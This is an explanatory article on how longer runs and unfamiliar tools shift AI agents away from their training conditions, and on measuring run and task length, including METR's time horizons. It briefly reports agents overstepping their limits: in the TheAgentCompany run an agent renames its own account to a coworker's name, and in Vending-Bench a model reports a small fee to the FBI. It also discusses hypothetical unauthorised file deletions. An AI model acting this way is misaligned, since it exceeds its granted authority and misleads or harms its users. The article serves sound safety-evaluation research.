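# Longer task horizons and novel tools as distribution shifts for AI agents

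## Agents, training data and distribution shift

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. The model reads a request, calls a tool such as a file search or an email client, reads the result, and calls another tool, until the task ends. Developers train agents on a limited collection of such tasks and then release them into offices, code repositories and browsers, where the work may run longer and the tools may differ. Whether agents still behave well in these settings is a practical safety question. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of a long-running model that the company's existing evaluations had missed. Publications on this question tend to report that some behaviour held up on "longer horizons" or with "new tools". Both phrases compare a test with the training data, so they mean little without a description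 of that data.

### The agent loop

In a hypothetical example, a company builds an office assistant with 12 tools, including tools for searching a shared drive, moving files, deleting files and sending email. No training run exceeds 40 tool calls. The company also teaches the assistant never to delete a file without the user's permission. It wants to know whether the assistant will still follow this rule 200 calls into a job, or after the IT department adds a thirteenth tool.

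The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called a scaffold (many papers say "harness"), supplies prompts, tools, memory and limits. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes how the scaffold converts incoming information into a format that the model can read, then parses the model's output and executes the commands in it. The scaffold presents each tool to the model as a schema, which consists of a name, a description and a list of arguments. For the deletion tool, these might be the name "delete_file", the description "Permanently removes a file from the shared drive" and one argument, the file's path. The model writes a call that fits the schema, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. One action and its result make up a step. The whole sequence from request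 to finish is a run, which papers also call a trajectory or rollout.

It is useful to distinguish the model from the scaffold. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. A scaffold can also change what the model reads. If the company replaces a scaffold that keeps every past message with one that summarises them after 20 calls, the assistant reads different text at call 21, even though the model and the task are unchanged.

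The loop has a compact notation. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, write the agent as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything that has happened so far:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t), \qquad h_t = (q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $a$ is an action, $o$ is the resulting observation, and $\theta$ denotes the model's trained parameters. For a language model, it is convenient to include the standing instructions and tool schemas in $q$. Each step adds an action and an observation to the history $h$, so the model's input differs at every step of a run.

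In this notation, the company has taught "never delete without permission" as a regularity in $\pi$ over the histories that came up in training. If the scaffold has kept everything, the history at call 41 is longer than any of those. The probability of an unauthorised deletion may well be the same there as at call 5, but this does not follow from the notation, and only a test can establish it.

### Shifts the agent meets and shifts it makes

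A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which people test or use it. For an agent, the situation is the history of the task so far, which can be unfamiliar because it is longer than the histories in training or because it involves new tools.

Some of the shift comes from changes in what the agent is given. A user may ask the assistant to reconcile two years of invoices, IT may replace the email client, or the drive may start returning error messages in another format. Lv and colleagues divide such changes into those affecting queries, tools, observations and whole domains. *DIVE* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks for tool use, divides the tool changes further. A test may contain tools that never appeared in training, familiar tools in new combinations, or familiar functions behind a different calling protocol.

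The rest comes from the agent, since much of the history consists of its own earlier actions and their results. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of failure modes, gives this feedback as the reason distribution shift is especially difficult for agents. The classic analysis, which predates language-model agents, is Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It studies learners that copy an expert, for example in steering a car in a racing game. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters, the bound on its expected mistakes over $T$ steps is $T^2\epsilon$ rather than $T\epsilon$, because a first mistake can lead to situations the expert never encountered, where the learner has no example to follow. With $\epsilon$ at one in a thousand, doubling the steps from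 40 to 80 raises the bound from 1.6 to 6.4 mistakes, while $T\epsilon$ rises from 0.04 to 0.08.

Quadratic growth is the worst case, but it does occur on some problems. Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DAgger, which lets the learner act, records the situations that result, asks the expert for the right action in each, and trains on all the collected data. If the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps, expected mistakes then grow roughly with $T$ instead of $T^2$. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own runs and receives rewards, shares some of this advantage because the training histories include the model's own mistakes. However, they include the consequences of those mistakes only until the training run ends. If a model misfiles a document at call 12, practice on 40-call runs covers the consequences at call 35 but not at call 150.

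Changes from outside and changes caused by the agent's own actions reinforce each other, an effect Lv and colleagues call "cascading". For example, the drive's search tool might now return an empty list where it used to return an error. At call 6 the assistant proceeds as if the folder were empty and writes a new copy of the quarterly report. At call 30 it finds two quarterly reports, one of which looks like clutter. Because of a small change in one tool, the assistant now has to decide whether to delete a report in a situation that no one designed.

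Not everyone would call the scene at call 30 a "shift". In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the interaction: how episodes start, how states turn into observations, how the policy runs in practice, how the environment responds, or how it assigns reward. They treat unusual data that arise while these mechanisms are unchanged as effects. In their usage, the altered search tool is the shift and the two reports are its consequence. This distinction helps avoid treating every strange history as proof that the environment has changed. A safety claim, though, must use "shift" in a wider sense that includes unusual histories, because the deletion rule could fail on a history the assistant itself produced, even if every tool were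 exactly as it was in training.

### Rare in training, or absent from it

"Outside the training distribution" covers two quite different conditions. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, separated them for image classifiers. Let $v$ be a value of some attribute, such as the colour red. In low-data drift, $v$ is much less common in training than in testing:

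$$p_{\text{train}}(v) \ll p_{\text{test}}(v)$$

In unseen data shift it never occurs in training at all:

$$p_{\text{train}}(v) = 0, \qquad p_{\text{test}}(v) > 0$$

A classifier that has to name shapes may have seen a handful of red ones, or none.

Suppose that 2% of the assistant's training runs went past 35 calls and none reached 60. A client whose jobs usually take 38 calls puts the assistant in a situation that was rare in training, while a client whose jobs take 60 puts it in one that never occurred. The company can address the rare case by sampling its few long runs more often, but reweighting cannot supply 60-call runs that the data does not contain. Papers on agents do not always distinguish the two conditions. Lv and colleagues, for example, refer to observations that are "absent or rare in training".

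Wiles and colleagues also require, for unseen data shift, that training contain at least two values of the attribute, because a model can learn that an attribute is irrelevant only if it varies in training. The assistant's training runs varied in length from 1 to 40 calls, so they gave some evidence that the deletion rule applies at any length. But if all 12 tools were present in every run, the model had no chance to learn that the rule is independent of the toolset. The company then has less reason to expect the rule to carry over to a thirteenth tool than to a forty-first call.

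### Where the terms come from

Researchers developed the vocabulary of distribution shift for systems that make one prediction at a time. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues used "dataset shift" for cases where the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and test. Their example is a spam filter that receives new kinds of spam. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) listed half a dozen other names for the same idea, including "concept drift" and "fracture points", and complained that the inconsistent terminology made the literature hard to search.

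Their distinction between covariate shift and concept shift is still needed for agents. In covariate shift the inputs change but the correct output for each input stays the same, whereas in concept shift the correct output changes. If the assistant's history is the input and the proper action is the output, a 200-call run is a covariate shift, because the histories are new but the deletion rule still applies. If the company later decides that the assistant may delete anything over seven years old, that is a concept shift. An assistant that still asks for permission after that change is out of date, which is a different problem from being unsafe.

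Reinforcement learning contributed the idea of a collection of tasks. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe each task by a "context", a seed or set of parameters that fixes everything about it, and ask how well a policy trained on some contexts performs on others. In Procgen, a suite of video games with machine-generated levels, the usual protocol trains on 200 levels and tests on the full range. The survey also borrows two terms from research on language: "productivity", the ability to go beyond the lengths in the training data, and "substitutivity", the ability to cope when synonyms replace familiar parts. Both are recognisable as earlier forms of today's claims about longer horizons and renamed tools.

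The older framework doesn't handle new tools well, because Kirk and colleagues assume that the set of available actions stays fixed across contexts, and adding a tool changes that set. Lv and colleagues drop this assumption and let the tool set at test time differ from the one in training.

### What makes a property an axis of shift

Kirk and colleagues point out that a Procgen seed completely determines a level, but its number does not indicate how much that level differs from the training levels, so level 7,000 is not identifiably further from them than level 201. A score on unseen seeds therefore measures generalisation only in a broad sense, without showing which factors the policy generalises over. Environments with adjustable factors can show this, because if the experimenter sets friction and gravity, a test at half the lowest friction used in training is a known distance outside the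 training range.

An axis of shift is a property that researchers can vary while holding others fixed. It must also have a stated range in training and a measurable value for each test case.

The number of tool calls in a run is a reasonably good measure of how far the run is from the assistant's training data. Training runs had between 1 and 40 calls. The calls in a test run are easy to count, and a run with 60 has 50% more than the training maximum. The company can also lengthen a job while keeping the same kind of task, drive and tools, for example by asking the assistant to file 55 invoices when the largest training job had 35. However, this also changes the amount of text in the history, because more calls leave more text there. By contrast, "real-world complexity", a common term in descriptions of agent tests, has no training range and no value for any particular case.

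Stating the training range for each property separately can mislead, because it leaves out which combinations occurred. Kirk and colleagues imagine a policy that trains with varying friction at fixed gravity, and with varying gravity at fixed friction. A test that varies both stays within the training ranges but combines the values in new ways. The assistant could have the same gap. If every training run above 20 calls was a filing job and every email job was short, a 40-call email job could be within the training range for length and use only familiar tools, even though training included nothing like it.

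Tools also have no natural order, unlike task lengths. The "range" for tools is a list, with 12 entries in the assistant's case, and a new tool is not on it. Judging how different a new tool is from the listed ones requires a measure of similarity, which the list does not provide. A new tool is a new category, and Kirk and colleagues expect extrapolation to new categories to be harder than extrapolation along an ordered scale.

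### What outsiders can conclude

The company might announce that it tested the assistant on longer tasks with new tools and that the assistant never deleted a file without permission. If the tests were runs of 60 calls with five additional tools, the result would be evidence about a real departure from the training record above, because the runs were 50% longer than any in training. If training had instead included runs of 300 calls, with a random draw from 400 tools each time, the same test would be well within the training range for length, and its tools might not be very novel. The company could also call a 30-call test "longer" because an earlier benchmark used ten-call tasks, even though 30 calls is below the assistant's training maximum.

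The announcement has other weaknesses. Task length and tools changed at the same time, so if the assistant had deleted something, nobody could have told which change caused it. Perhaps none of the five new tools could delete anything.

Developers of commercial models seldom publish how long the agent's runs were in training or which tools they included. An outside evaluator could run the assistant at 10, 50 and 200 calls and plot how often it breaks the rule, but could not mark the longest training run on the plot. If the line stays flat up to 200 calls, the assistant's adherence to the rule might generalise to longer runs, or training might have included runs of that length. A jump at 60 calls might mark the end of the training range or the point at which the tasks became more difficult. Wibowo and colleagues likewise argue in their taxonomy that when the source of a shift is unknown, the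 observed change in performance cannot support a claim about robustness to that source.

Academic groups address this difficulty by doing the training themselves. Lv and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 6,050 examples and tested it on 880, after making sure that none of the test variations appeared in the training examples. *DIVE* likewise defines each shift relative to its own training data. This is far better than leaving the training data undescribed, but "unseen" then means only that something was absent from the data the researchers added. The underlying model had already been trained on a great deal of other material, which very likely included code and manuals full of commands for deleting files. Such a study can usually establish only that a tool or task length was absent from the last stage of training.

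## Measuring the length of a run: steps, tokens and clock time

The company states the office assistant's training limit as 40 tool calls, but it could have used tokens or minutes. A test run that exceeds the training maximum in one unit may fall well below it in another. All of these units measure realised length, which is how long a particular run turned out to be. It depends on the agent and the scaffold as well as on the task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations. The number of operations a task requires and the time a person would need for it are properties of the task, and have to be measured in other ways.

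### What each measure counts

A model turn is one exchange in which the scaffold sends text and the model writes a response. A tool call is a request in that response to run one tool, and each call counts as one step. Many scaffolds accept several calls in one response, so five file searches may take five turns or only one. A response may also contain no calls. An extreme case occurred in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test of agents that manage a simulated vending machine. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini began to write out what it was about to do instead of calling its tools in the required format. The run continued for about 1,300 more messages without a working tool call.

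Counts of tool calls also depend on which agents they include. The main agent in Vending-Bench delegates physical work, such as restocking the machine, to a sub-agent, and the published counts of the main agent's tool use leave out the sub-agent's calls.

Tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Suppose that at turn $k$ the model reads $c_k$ tokens and writes $g_k$. Then $c_k$ is the number of tokens visible at once, and a run of $K$ turns has two totals, the tokens generated and the tokens processed:

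$$G = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k, \qquad P = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (c_k + g_k)$$

A model that reasons at length before each call has a higher $G$ than a terse one that takes the same actions. $P$ depends mainly on how much of the history the scaffold sends back at each turn. If the instructions, tool schemas and request take $b$ tokens, each turn adds $a$ tokens and the scaffold keeps everything, the total that the model reads is

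$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k = Kb + a\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

With $b$ at 4,000 and $a$ at 500, the assistant reads 550,000 tokens over 40 turns and 10.75 million over 200. Five times as many turns produce almost twenty times as much reading, because the model rereads the early steps at every later turn. (Some providers reuse the computation for unchanged text and log those tokens separately, so even this total can differ between logs of the same run.)

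Many scaffolds avoid this growth through compaction, which means summarizing or dropping older history. In Vending-Bench, the model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens. Most runs still use around 25 million tokens, but nearly all of these probably come from rereading the same history rather than from new events. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and the model writes about half of them, so reading 25,000 tokens before writing each one would add up to 25 million.

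Clock time runs from the start of the task to its end, including any time the model spends writing, tools spend running or anyone spends waiting. An hour-long software build adds an hour to the run but perhaps only one step. Clock time also depends on how the developer serves the model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the example of a fast mode in which Claude Opus 4.6 writes 2.5 times as quickly as usual. Running sub-agents in parallel also shortens clock time, since three of them can do half an hour of work in ten minutes.

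In a simulation, a run's length can also be measured in simulated time. Each tool in Vending-Bench advances the simulated time by five minutes to five hours, so a run of five to ten real hours can cover more than 200 simulated days.

### One job under two scaffolds

Suppose the assistant has to file 30 invoices of about 3,000 tokens each, and the company runs the job once under each of two scaffolds. In both, the instructions, schemas and request take 4,000 tokens. Each call takes 50 tokens to write, moving a file returns 50 tokens, and the final report takes 200.

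Scaffold A accepts one call per turn, returns 200 tokens of an invoice at a time and keeps only the ten latest calls and their results. For ten of the invoices, the first 200 tokens don't show the supplier's name, so the assistant has to make a second call for each. Each turn takes four seconds. Scaffold B accepts ten calls per turn, returns whole invoices and keeps all calls and results. Its turns take ten seconds, but the shared drive holds each batch of calls in a queue for two minutes.

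| Measure | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Model turns | 71 | 7 |
| Tool calls (steps) | 70 | 60 |
| Tokens generated | 3,700 | 3,200 |
| Tokens processed | about 410,000 | about 495,000 |
| Most tokens visible at once | about 6,000 | 98,500 |
| Clock time | about 5 minutes | about 13 minutes |

Both runs file the same 30 invoices, but the run under scaffold A is longer in turns, steps and tokens generated, while the run under scaffold B is longer in tokens processed, tokens visible and minutes.

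The two runs also depart from training in different ways. If the training scaffold accepted one call per turn and kept the whole history, with the same 4,000 and 500 tokens as before, then no training run had more than 40 calls or 23,500 visible tokens. The run under A has more than 40 calls but far fewer than 23,500 visible tokens. The run under B exceeds both limits and has four times the training maximum of visible tokens, although its seven turns would make it a short run if length were measured in turns.

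If the assistant regularly deleted invoices without permission under B but never under A, the number of steps probably wouldn't explain the difference, since runs under A have more steps. The amount of visible text, the batching of calls and the delays could all still explain it.

### Runs that the counts misrepresent

Wang and colleagues describe a run from *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark set in an imaginary software start-up with a chat server and simulated coworkers. The run was long by most measures, but very little happened. The agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different coworker and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. The run ended after 98 actions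 and 22 minutes, with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

Only two of the 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Both came before the 81 turns of waiting, so within roughly the first 17 actions. A study that sorted runs by length would count the unauthorised renaming as a failure of a long run, even though the agent would have done the same damage if the scaffold had stopped it at action 20. Wang and colleagues therefore list external changes as a component of a run's length, alongside turns, tool calls, tokens and time.

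Conversely, an agent with command-line access can edit or delete 400 files with one command, which the log records as one turn, one tool call and a few dozen tokens. The office assistant's deletion tool takes one path per call, so deleting the same files would need 400 calls, ten times the training maximum. The shell version is a very short run by every measure of realised length, and it has only one point at which the agent could stop and ask for permission.

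An agent that repeats a failed action fifty times adds fifty steps and much nearly identical text to the run without changing its environment. Step counts therefore partly measure failure. If a researcher compares short runs with long ones, the long group will probably contain more runs in which the agent was stuck, which may explain any difference in behaviour.

Waiting has little effect on any measure except clock time. Suppose the assistant asks a manager at 6 p.m. whether it may delete a folder, and the manager agrees at 8 a.m. the next day. The run has lasted 14 hours, with two decisions (whether to ask and whether to delete) and little added to its history. But if a colleague saved new files in the folder at 7 p.m., the manager may have approved the deletion without knowing about them.

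Chen and colleagues define an episode as one complete attempt at a task and a session as a continuous period of interaction, and point out that one episode may span several sessions. If the assistant makes 30 calls on Monday, saves some notes and makes 30 more on Tuesday, each session stays within the training maximum of 40 calls, but the whole episode exceeds it at 60. Only the notes carry over into Tuesday's visible text. A company that reports the length of its test runs should say whether it counted by session or by episode.

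### Long runs, long contexts and long-term memory

The Monday-and-Tuesday job is a long run that does not need a long context. Chen and colleagues complain that the literature confuses long-horizon tasks, long context and long-term memory. They use "long-horizon" to refer to the number of actions that a task requires. Long context refers to the number of tokens that the model can read at once, which depends on the model and the software that serves it. The whole system has long-term memory if information from one step or session is still available at a later one. Realised length, like the number of actions required, is independent of context and memory.

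An assistant that reads one 300-page contract and answers a question about it has a short run and a long context. An agent under scaffold A could make 1,000 calls without its context growing much beyond 6,000 tokens in any one call. When Anthropic had an agent run a small shop in its office, the full history of the business would not have fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once. An assistant that remembers from one day to the next that a user prefers PDF files has long-term memory, even if none of its runs exceeds five calls.

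Memory can make a short session unlike those in training. For example, a user might allow the assistant to delete drafts of the annual report on Monday, and the assistant might save this as "user allows deletion of drafts". A six-call session on Thursday is well within the training range for steps and tokens. But if training never included saved notes, the assistant has had no practice in judging how far an old permission extends.

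An agent can have a memory tool without relying on it. The agents in Vending-Bench could store information in a scratchpad, a key-value store and a searchable database. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day and never retrieved one. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may have helped it reason. A log should therefore record what the agent reads back as well as what it saves.

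### Choosing a measure for a suspected cause

An evaluator who expects behaviour to change in longer runs usually has a cause in mind, and the choice of measure should depend on that cause. One possible cause is that instructions get further from the point at which the model writes. The deletion rule is at the beginning of the assistant's input, and the text between it and the latest result grows as the run continues. A suitable measure for this cause is the number of tokens in the context, or more exactly the number between the rule and the point at which the model writes. Turns are an acceptable substitute only if each adds a similar amount of text.

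Compaction complicates this measure, because the distance to an instruction has no meaning once the instruction is no longer in the input. Under scaffold A, the rule is never more than about 6,000 tokens away, but a note the assistant finds at call 3, saying that the finance team still needs a certain file, is gone from the input ten calls later. In such cases, an evaluator should record whether the exact wording is still in the input and how many times the scaffold has compacted the history.

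Vending-Bench provides some evidence about how the amount of visible text relates to failure. The individual tasks are simple, such as ordering stock or setting a price, yet every model had runs that broke down. Typically, the model assumed that an order had arrived when it was still on its way, then pursued some irrelevant remedy. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up reporting a daily fee of two dollars to the FBI as cybercrime. For each model, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the visible history reached its 30,000-token limit and stopped growing. Across nine models, the correlation was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept making sales for 51 days after reaching the limit, whereas Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before reaching it.

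Growth in visible text therefore cannot explain all the breakdowns, but it may contribute to them. When Backlund and Petersson limited GPT-4o mini's visible history to 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, it did worse with more history. This is weak evidence, because they tested one small model with five runs per setting. The correlation is also weak evidence, because it compares averages of nine models that differ in many other ways. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and the outcome measured was sales rather than obedience to a rule.

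A second possible cause is that longer runs contain more decisions. OpenAI writes that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Tool calls are a better measure of this than tokens, and calls at which the agent could break the rule are better still. A 60-call run in which the agent only searches for files gives it no opportunity to delete one. Model turns are the better unit if the agent decides once per turn, for example when it selects ten files for deletion in a single response. Whether longer runs change the agent's behaviour or only give it more chances to fail is a separate question.

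While the agent works, people may edit files, withdraw permissions and reply to messages. These changes depend more on elapsed time than on the agent's activity, so clock time is the right measure for them, as long as it is measured in the agent's environment. A simulator can skip a night in one second and still test whether the assistant checks an old permission, provided the simulated colleagues have changed something overnight. Leaving the assistant idle for 14 real hours in a sandbox where nothing happens would not test this.

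The number of tokens generated is useful if the suspected cause is the agent's own earlier writing, since it indicates how much of that writing later inputs could contain. The evaluator would have to check this, because the scaffold may have removed some of the text. The number of tokens processed is harder to justify as an axis of shift. It largely determines computing cost, but it combines the number of turns with the amount of text visible at each turn, and an evaluator can measure those separately.

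### How long agents run in practice

Published sources often give run lengths in one of these units without defining it. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) showed a chart that puts typical tests of tool use at about 10 turns, SWE-Bench Pro (a set of programming tasks) at 75 and the second version of the Vending-Bench benchmark at 2,000. He cautioned that he had generated the chart with Claude and had not surveyed every benchmark.

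The figure of 2,000 turns for version 2 may represent about twice as many model turns as the original benchmark's limit of 2,000 messages, because only about half of those messages came from the model. The original ended a run at the message limit, however many simulated days had passed. Version 2 runs for a full simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so the number of turns depends on how the agent works.

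The most detailed data on real use concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic measured how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. It calls this a turn, although it may contain many model turns in the sense used above. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026 and then fell somewhat. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work. These durations are not comparable with the nearly five hours that the evaluation group METR reports for Claude Opus 4.5, because METR's figure is the time the tasks would take a person.

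A later analysis, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each user prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. That suggests roughly 40 actions per session, which is also the office assistant's training maximum.

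The choice of unit also makes a large difference in the real data. Prompts from novices typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and prompts from experts to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts' turns were more than twice as long as novices' measured in actions, but more than five times as long measured in words.

These figures describe interactive use of one product, mostly for programming. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, which makes up a substantial share of activity and might well include longer runs. Anthropic also cannot measure the length of runs by agents that other companies build on its models, because it has no reliable way to link their separate requests into sessions.

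Anthropic's definition of a turn also makes safety harder to study, because a turn ends whenever the assistant asks the user for permission. Requests for approval or confirmation accounted for 11% of the cases in which Claude Code stopped on its own. An assistant that obeys the deletion rule ends its turn to ask, while one that ignores the rule keeps working. Long turns would therefore contain more violations than short ones even if length had no effect on the assistant's behaviour. Counting steps over the whole task avoids this distortion, because asking the user a question doesn't end the count.

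## Measuring the length of a task: required actions and human working time

A measure of task length that doesn't depend on the agent has to leave out retries, waiting and detours. Some researchers count the actions or stages a task requires, while METR measures how long the task takes a skilled person.

### The fewest actions that will do

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's required length, $H^*$, as the smallest number of effective actions an optimal policy needs to complete it. In the paper's example, the shortest way to find and buy wireless headphones for under 200 dollars on a shopping site takes eight actions, starting with a search, a price filter and a sort by rating and ending at the checkout. $H^*$ is therefore 8, even if an agent clicks fifty times.

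Required length depends on the tools but not on the agent. Suppose the office assistant has to file 30 invoices, opening each one to see where it belongs and then moving it. If opening an invoice and moving it take one call each, the required length is 60. If IT adds a tool that moves any number of files in one call, the required length falls to 31, even though the job is the same.

The number of required actions also depends on whether the rules are part of the task. Suppose a user asks the assistant to delete ten duplicate files, and a rule says it must ask before deleting. The shortest route takes eleven calls if the assistant follows the rule and ten if it doesn't. If an evaluator leaves the rule out of the task description, the "optimal" policy will break it.

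Finding the minimum number of actions can be difficult. Wang, Bai and colleagues list three ways: a demonstration by an expert, an oracle solver (a program given full information about the environment) and a formal specification of the task. A demonstration gives only an upper limit, since the expert may have missed a shorter route. An oracle may give too low a figure, because it can, for example, go straight to the folder that holds the answer and skip the searching a real agent would have to do. For a request such as "find out why sales fell in March", probably nobody can state the minimum.

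### Stages and the order between them

Required length doesn't show how the parts of a task fit together. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) therefore propose reporting two other numbers. One is the number of separately checkable stages, where a stage ends when its result passes a stated test rather than after a certain number of calls. The other is dependency depth, the number of stages in the longest chain where each stage needs the one before it.

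A hundred independent renames make up a hundred stages with a dependency depth of 1, so an agent that gets the fortieth wrong can still get the other 99 right. A database migration with four stages has a dependency depth of 4, because each stage depends on the one before it. The agent changes the schema (the structure of the database's tables), then the code that stores data in those tables, then the API through which other programs request the data, and finally the client program that uses the API. A mistake in the schema can ruin all three later stages.

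The paper by Wang, Bai and colleagues uses "depth" differently. Its "compositional depth" counts nested sub-goals or conditional branches. The plan "if A holds do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" has a depth of 3, while any purely sequential workflow has a depth of 1. The migration would score 1 on this scale and 4 on the other paper's, so anyone reporting that agents fail on "deeper" tasks needs to say which definition they are using.

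All of these numbers depend on how someone chooses to describe the task, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge about their own two. If the engineers treat the storage code and the API as one stage, the migration has three stages and a depth of 3. If they add a final check that no document still links to an old file name, the renames have 101 stages and a depth of 2. Some dependencies are also specific to one solution, since another valid design might let the engineers update the client earlier. Stages described as independent can also become dependent during a run, because the agent does all hundred renames in one shared history.

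Peng and colleagues recommend that domain experts write or review the division of a task into stages, that benchmark developers publish it, and that researchers repeat their analysis under several reasonable divisions. This should make comparisons within one benchmark fairly safe, but it doesn't make stage counts from different papers equivalent.

### How METR times a task

Measuring a task by human working time doesn't require dividing it into actions or finding its shortest solution. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes METR's method and applies it to 170 tasks. The shortest take a person seconds, such as choosing which file in a list is most likely to contain a password. One eight-hour task is to write code for graphics processors to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. The longest takes 30 hours.

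METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and used its own staff for the shortest tasks. On the main group of tasks, people worked in the same software environment as the agents and earned bonuses for success and speed. The study drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

The human duration of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose three people finish a task in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and a fourth gives up after three hours. The fourth attempt is excluded, so the duration is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, which is 60 minutes. The ordinary average would be 70 minutes. METR prefers the geometric mean because human times have a long tail of slow attempts, and because the geometric mean predicts the models' results better.

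Each agent then attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study, and METR records each run as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. Finally, it fits a curve for each agent:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the human duration of the task, $h$ is the agent's time horizon and $\beta$ describes how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%.

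Suppose an agent succeeds in 77% of its runs on half-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. The odds of success are about 3.3 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 3.3 on the long ones, and the natural logarithms of these odds are 1.2 and −1.2. Eight hours is half an hour doubled four times, so the log odds fall by 2.4 over four doublings, which makes $\beta$ 0.6. The log odds reach zero after two doublings, so the agent's 50% time horizon is two hours. Real results don't lie exactly on a curve like this, so METR uses logistic regression to find the $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit all of an agent's results. METR also gives less weight to each task that comes from a large family of similar ones.

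The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 puts the 80% horizon 2.3 doublings below two hours, at about 24 minutes. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The same two parameters determine both horizons, so the 80% figure isn't a separate measurement.

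### Reading a time horizon

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. It is often misread as the time an agent can work alone, an interpretation METR explicitly rejects in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it tracks its results. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go, and they have less to look up.

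The estimates are also imprecise. METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 has a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR computes such intervals by randomly resampling task families, tasks and runs thousands of times and recalculating the horizon each time. In a note for METR on the limits of the measure, one of the method's main authors admits to having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon.

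An agent's chance of success on individual tasks near its 50% horizon can be far from even. In METR's results, GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern when they reanalysed METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome. A standard version of METR's curve that treats each attempt as independent predicts about 60%. Whether a model can do a task evidently depends a good deal on features other than how long the task takes a human.

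### Choices that move the number

The measured time depends most on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on a handful of real issues in METR's own software. On one issue, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor needed 81. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and lower than expected from the maintainers' times. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. For the invoices, the equivalent choice would be between a clerk who knows every supplier and a temp who has just started.

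Excluding failed human attempts also affects the result. METR excludes them partly because many people gave up for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or a payment scheme that rewarded moving on to the next task. But on the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and the successful attempts alone probably underestimate how long those tasks take people. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

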